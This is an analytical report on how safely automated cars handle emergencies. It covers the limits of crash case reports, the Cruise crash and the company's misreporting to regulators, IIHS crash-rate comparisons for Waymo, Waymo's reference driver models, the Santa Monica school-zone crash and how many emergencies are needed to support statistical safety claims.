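Case reports overrepresent failures. If a car brakes in time for a child, there may be no injury, complaint or investigation, and nobody outside the company learns how close it came. These eight events therefore cannot show how often automated cars handle emergencies badly, or how often they face a true dilemma. None of the eight involved a choice between victims, but even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with such choices making up as much as 31% of all such events, at 95% confidence. Because this sample is not random, the real share could be higher or much lower.

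Crash reports might also omit dilemmas that a car handled well. If a car hit a parked vehicle at low speed to avoid hitting a cyclist, the report might describe only minor damage to the parked vehicle, and the cyclist would appear only if somebody examined the car's data. Dilemmas may therefore be more common than they appear from published investigations, though they are probably still rare compared with failures of recognition.

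Investigators also depend on companies for most of their evidence. On the morning after the Cruise crash, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, but the staff who briefed regulators did not mention it. They planned to show a video and let it "speak for itself", but Quinn Emanuel found that internet problems had probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. California suspended the company's driverless permit that month. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

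The Cruise reports have their own limits. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, but its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length and contains nothing about General Motors'. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and said it could not guarantee they were complete. The account of what the software detected therefore comes from the company whose conduct was in question. This does not make Exponent's conclusions wrong, and several of them are unflattering to Cruise.

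Companies also withhold information about how well their fallbacks work. In January 2026, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled or give a timeline of the blackout (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). At a city hearing in March, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car in service. The city would need these figures to estimate how many ambulances the next blackout might delay.

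What outsiders can check depends on how much detail is published. The NTSB published the Tempe car's speeds and braking limits, so anyone can estimate what earlier braking would have achieved. Cruise's public copy of the Exponent report has many of its technical pages blacked out, including much of its account of what the sensors detected in the 2.9 seconds between the Nissan's impact and the Cruise car's. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the car could have recognised in that time that it needed to brake.

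## Crash statistics and comparison with a model human driver

Researchers estimate how often driverless cars crash by dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven, since case reports can't show the rate. They then compare the result with the rate for human drivers. The most careful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The study covers July 2021 to December 2024, although Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* dates the reduction to last year and gives it as roughly 65%.

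### Crashes per mile

The result depends on what counts as a crash. For most of that period, US companies had to report almost any contact involving an automated car, even a scraped undercarriage, whereas human drivers leave over half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of damage to the car's exposed sensors. They counted every crash in which an airbag went off, but usually excluded crashes in which somebody complained of pain and then left.

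Removing duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes left 736 cases from all companies, of which 159 met or might have met this test. Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of these, including 64 with no human driver. Those 64 occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles. Both rates exclude freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

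The test is subjective, but a few borderline cases would not change the conclusion, because about 200 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in the sample would have to count as crashes for Waymo's rate to match the human one. The mix of cities doesn't explain the gap either, since weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

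The evidence is much weaker for particular kinds of crash.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
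| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

Waymo's own figures from March 2026 cover only crashes with a reported injury and compare them with a human benchmark. Waymo lists 5 such crashes with pedestrians against a benchmark of 66, 7 with cyclists against 46, and 57 front-to-rear crashes against 102. Across all crash types, the total is 111 against 645, or 83% fewer. The cyclist figures look much better than those from the IIHS, but the IIHS had data on only three cyclist crashes and also counted crashes without injuries.

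Driverless cars have lower injury counts partly because many of them carry nobody. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty when they crashed. Having fewer occupants to injure benefits the public, unless empty cars add enough traffic to cancel the benefit, but it is not evidence of how well the software drives.

Outsiders know much less about other operators. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Before Cruise stopped operating without drivers in 2023, it had 41 driverless crashes that met the researchers' criteria. Zoox had 10 crashes, including those with a person supervising. Without mileage, researchers can't calculate a crash rate for either company. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during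 their rollout in Austin, but gives no figures.

### What a crash rate leaves out

A car can crash less often because it gets into fewer dangerous situations or because it handles them better. A severe conflict is a situation in which a crash will follow unless somebody brakes or steers sharply. The crash rate combines two quantities:

crashes per mile = severe conflicts per mile × share of those conflicts that end in a crash

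Suppose human drivers meet 40 severe conflicts per million miles and crash in 10% of them, which gives 4 crashes. A driverless car that keeps a longer distance and never speeds might meet 4 conflicts and crash in 30% of them, which gives 1.2. Its crash rate would be 70% lower, close to the real figure for Waymo, even though it was three times as likely to crash once in a conflict. A car that met more conflicts but crashed in a smaller share of them could have the same crash rate. Published crash rates do not show which case applies because nobody reports the conflicts that end without contact.

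The software also had little to decide in many of the crashes. The Waymo car was stationary before impact in 28 of the 64, and Teoh and colleagues judged that it was not the main contributor in 54. Only 24 of the cars were travelling at 11 mph or more.

The IIHS data show no clear sign that Waymo's crashes are milder than human drivers' crashes, as we would expect if its cars were especially good at reducing harm when a crash was imminent. Of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo car had someone inside, 15 (45%) caused an injury or had an unknown injury outcome, compared with 42% for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true share for Waymo could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The comparison also mixes crashes at very different speeds.

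Crash counts leave out the harm that emergency manoeuvres cause without a collision. A TechCrunch investigation cited by Engadget found that Waymo and Zoox cars had injured dozens of test drivers in a year. The injuries included whiplash, and sudden braking was the most common cause. Some of those stops may have prevented a crash, but others were reactions to debris that did not exist.

### How reference driver models work

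Teoh and colleagues warn that a car is not "safe" just because it crashes less often than people do, since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A stricter comparison uses a reference driver model, which is a computer model of a careful human driver. Engineers run it in a reconstruction of a real conflict to estimate what such a driver would have done.

Waymo's earlier model is called NIEON, for "Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict". It estimates when an alert driver who is already looking at the danger would react. It measures reaction time from the moment events first differ from what the driver expected, such as when a car that should be waiting begins to pull out.

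The newer model, which Waymo (2026) calls the Reference Driver (ReD), also chooses the manoeuvre. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) describes the model. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that living things act to keep surprise low. An imminent crash is very surprising and very unwelcome to a driver.

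At each moment, the simulated driver goes through these steps:

1. It estimates where the other vehicle is from how large it looks and how fast it is growing in view. If the growth is too slow for a person to notice, the simulated driver does not detect it.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that obey the rules of the road, but it relaxes this assumption once the other driver breaks a rule.
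3. It checks how badly its present plan would turn out on those paths and adds the result to a running total of surprise.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, it samples a limited number of new plans and picks the best one it finds. Until then, it keeps to the old plan.

The running total *E* can be written as

*E*(next) = *E*(now) + λ × (−*G*)

where *G* is the value of the present plan, which is strongly negative if a crash is likely, and λ sets how quickly surprise builds up. If the threshold is 1 and each step adds 0.1, the simulated driver changes its plan after ten steps. If each step adds 0.5, it does so after two. People likewise react faster when danger develops faster.

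The best plan is the one with the lowest expected free energy. This measure balances preferences for keeping the desired speed, staying in the lane, avoiding harsh braking and steering, and keeping a safe margin. It also favors plans that avoid a collision or, failing that, lower the impact speed, so the model contains a simple harm function. A further term favors plans that would reveal more about an uncertain situation.

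In one simulation, a model driver follows 1.5 seconds behind another car, both travelling at 15 m/s, when the car ahead brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to respond, and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake. Its car covers 21 metres in those 1.4 seconds.

### How well the Reference Driver matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict. In the first, a car ahead braked suddenly. Across 896 simulations, the model's response times rose with the initial gap, much as human response times did in an earlier analysis of many studies. The model also braked harder when the danger was more urgent.

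In the second scenario, an oncoming car entered the driver's lane. For the human data, 21 or 22 people drove each version in a simulator in Leeds. When the other car cut across sharply, most people escaped by steering towards the opposite lane, and when it only partly entered their lane, they steered towards the shoulder. At an angle in between, most of them crashed, probably because they could not tell where the other car would go. The model reproduced all three patterns and crashed in 82.3% of the in-between runs. When it evaluated ten times as many plans, its crash rate in those runs fell to 51.6%.

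The third conflict, in which a car turned right at a junction without giving way, is the best test because the researchers had tuned the model by hand only on the other two. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those in a Canadian simulator study. Like the study's participants, the model avoided most crashes when the other car started from rest but often crashed when that car never stopped.

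This is good evidence that the model predicts how ordinary attentive people react to one other car. It is less clear whether the model represents the "careful, competent" driver that Waymo describes. When Schumann and colleagues removed the assumption that other drivers obey the rules, the model avoided nearly every crash at the junction. The benchmark is therefore lenient partly because it reproduces the human habit of trusting other drivers for too long. The researchers kept that habit because the simulated driver is unrealistically timid in normal traffic without it, but a regulator might reasonably expect a machine to do better.

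Waymo also has a stake in the result. According to the preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), four of its seven authors worked for Waymo, and the company funded part of the work at Delft University of Technology. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so independent researchers can test the model on other conflicts.

### Santa Monica and the meaning of "unavoidable"

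Waymo said that its car in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company called this "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

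Waymo did not publish the calculation behind its 14 mph figure, and The Robot Report notes that the figure is hard to verify because the company had not released a video. As a rough check, if the car and the human both brake at 7 m/s², a human who starts braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car would hit at 14 mph instead of 6. Shortening or lengthening that delay by 0.1 seconds would change the human's impact speed to about 12 or 16 mph. It is therefore plausible that the car did better in the last moment, but the 14 mph figure is only approximate.

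Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to the comparison itself. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful driver would have taken extra care before the child was visible, because there were double-parked cars, other children and a crossing guard. He says a child stepping out in those conditions is normal at school dropoff. He also says that models such as NIEON measure only the reaction to a hazard once it appears, so they leave out the earlier decision about speed.

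He makes the same point about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable. A careful driver who saw someone park in a busy shopping street might have slowed down or moved over before the door opened.

William Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic, offered a reasonable defense of Waymo. He told KQED that its cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the child much harder (KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). The NTSB gives the limit at the crash site as 25 mph, so the car was going 8 mph below it. But the car had just turned left at a stop sign and may still have been speeding up, so its low speed isn't strong evidence of caution.

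Koopman and Riggs compare the car with different drivers. If the girl had appeared at the same distance from an attentive driver going 25 mph, with the reaction time implied by Waymo's figure, the driver would have hit her at almost full speed. An attentive, law-abiding driver could therefore have done far worse than the Waymo car. But a driver with the same reaction time who had slowed to about 12 mph because of the school would have stopped in time.

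Koopman's objection is therefore the stronger one for judging whether the crash was avoidable. His argument doesn't show that most people would have slowed that much, and he acknowledges that outsiders don't know how Waymo's car had adapted to the scene. But a company that compares its car with a "careful" driver has to decide how such a driver would approach a school.

The newer model could help with this in principle. Waymo says ReD can represent proactive avoidance, in which a driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. An earlier version simulated driving past objects that block the view. However, the published tests of the new model began with ordinary driving and measured how it responded to another car, not how it slowed for a child still hidden from view. Schumann and colleagues write that the model still needs to better account for how drivers notice pedestrians moving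 in from the side and how they reason about several hidden road users at once.

Engineers also choose the desired speed that the simulated driver tries to keep. A fast approach near a school will tend to look acceptable if they set that speed at 25 mph and unacceptable if they set it at 12 mph. To answer Koopman, Waymo would have to run the model from the stop sign onwards, with the parked cars and the other children in the scene, and justify the desired speed with data on how careful drivers behave near schools. Its announcement of ReD gives no result for Santa Monica.

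The federal investigations cover the car's approach as well as the last second before impact. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 3,067 cars, covering how the software is meant to behave near schools at drop-off times, whether it obeys posted limits and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause by early September 2026. Its investigators have footage from the school's camera and from the car, so they can check the timing, which outsiders cannot.

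Another federal inquiry concerns school buses. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall was adequate (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars have been perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around stopped school buses. If he is right, the fleet's low overall crash rate hid a serious weakness in one situation.

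### How many emergencies would be enough

Measuring emergency decisions directly takes a large number of emergencies. If a system fails in a share *p* of them, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system handles ten cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, and a claim that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. If one case fails, the 1% claim requires about 475 cases.

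Driverless fleets record few severe crashes by comparison. The table gives estimates, based on the IIHS counts for Waymo, of how far the fleet would have to drive to record 300 crashes of each kind.

| Kind of crash | Number in 50 million driverless miles | Miles needed for 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that met the IIHS test | 64 | 234 million |
| Waymo car travelling at 11 mph or more | 24 | 625 million |
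| Serious injury | 2 | 7.5 billion |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 15 billion |

The last two rows are very uncertain because they rest on one or two crashes, so they show only the rough scale. Waymo's cars drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024. At that pace, 15 billion miles would take 375 years, although the fleet has grown quickly since. Waymo's newer injury figures include only 18 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Even if the cars had chosen the best available manoeuvre in all 18, their true failure rate could still be as high as 15%.

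Counting conflicts that end without contact would make the task easier. If the cars avoid a crash in nine out of ten severe conflicts, the 24 crashes at 11 mph or more imply about 240 conflicts, and recording 300 would take only 63 million miles. Companies could count conflicts without contact from their own recordings, but federal rules require them to report only crashes. These conflicts would also show only how well a car avoids a collision, not how it chooses when no safe option is left.

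The cases also have to be independent and come from the same system. Three hundred conflicts at ten similar junctions provide less information than 300 in different places, because one flaw could affect every conflict at a junction. Software updates can also make earlier cases less relevant. The Santa Monica car ran Waymo's fifth-generation system, and its record supports claims about a later system only if the later one handles emergencies at least as well.
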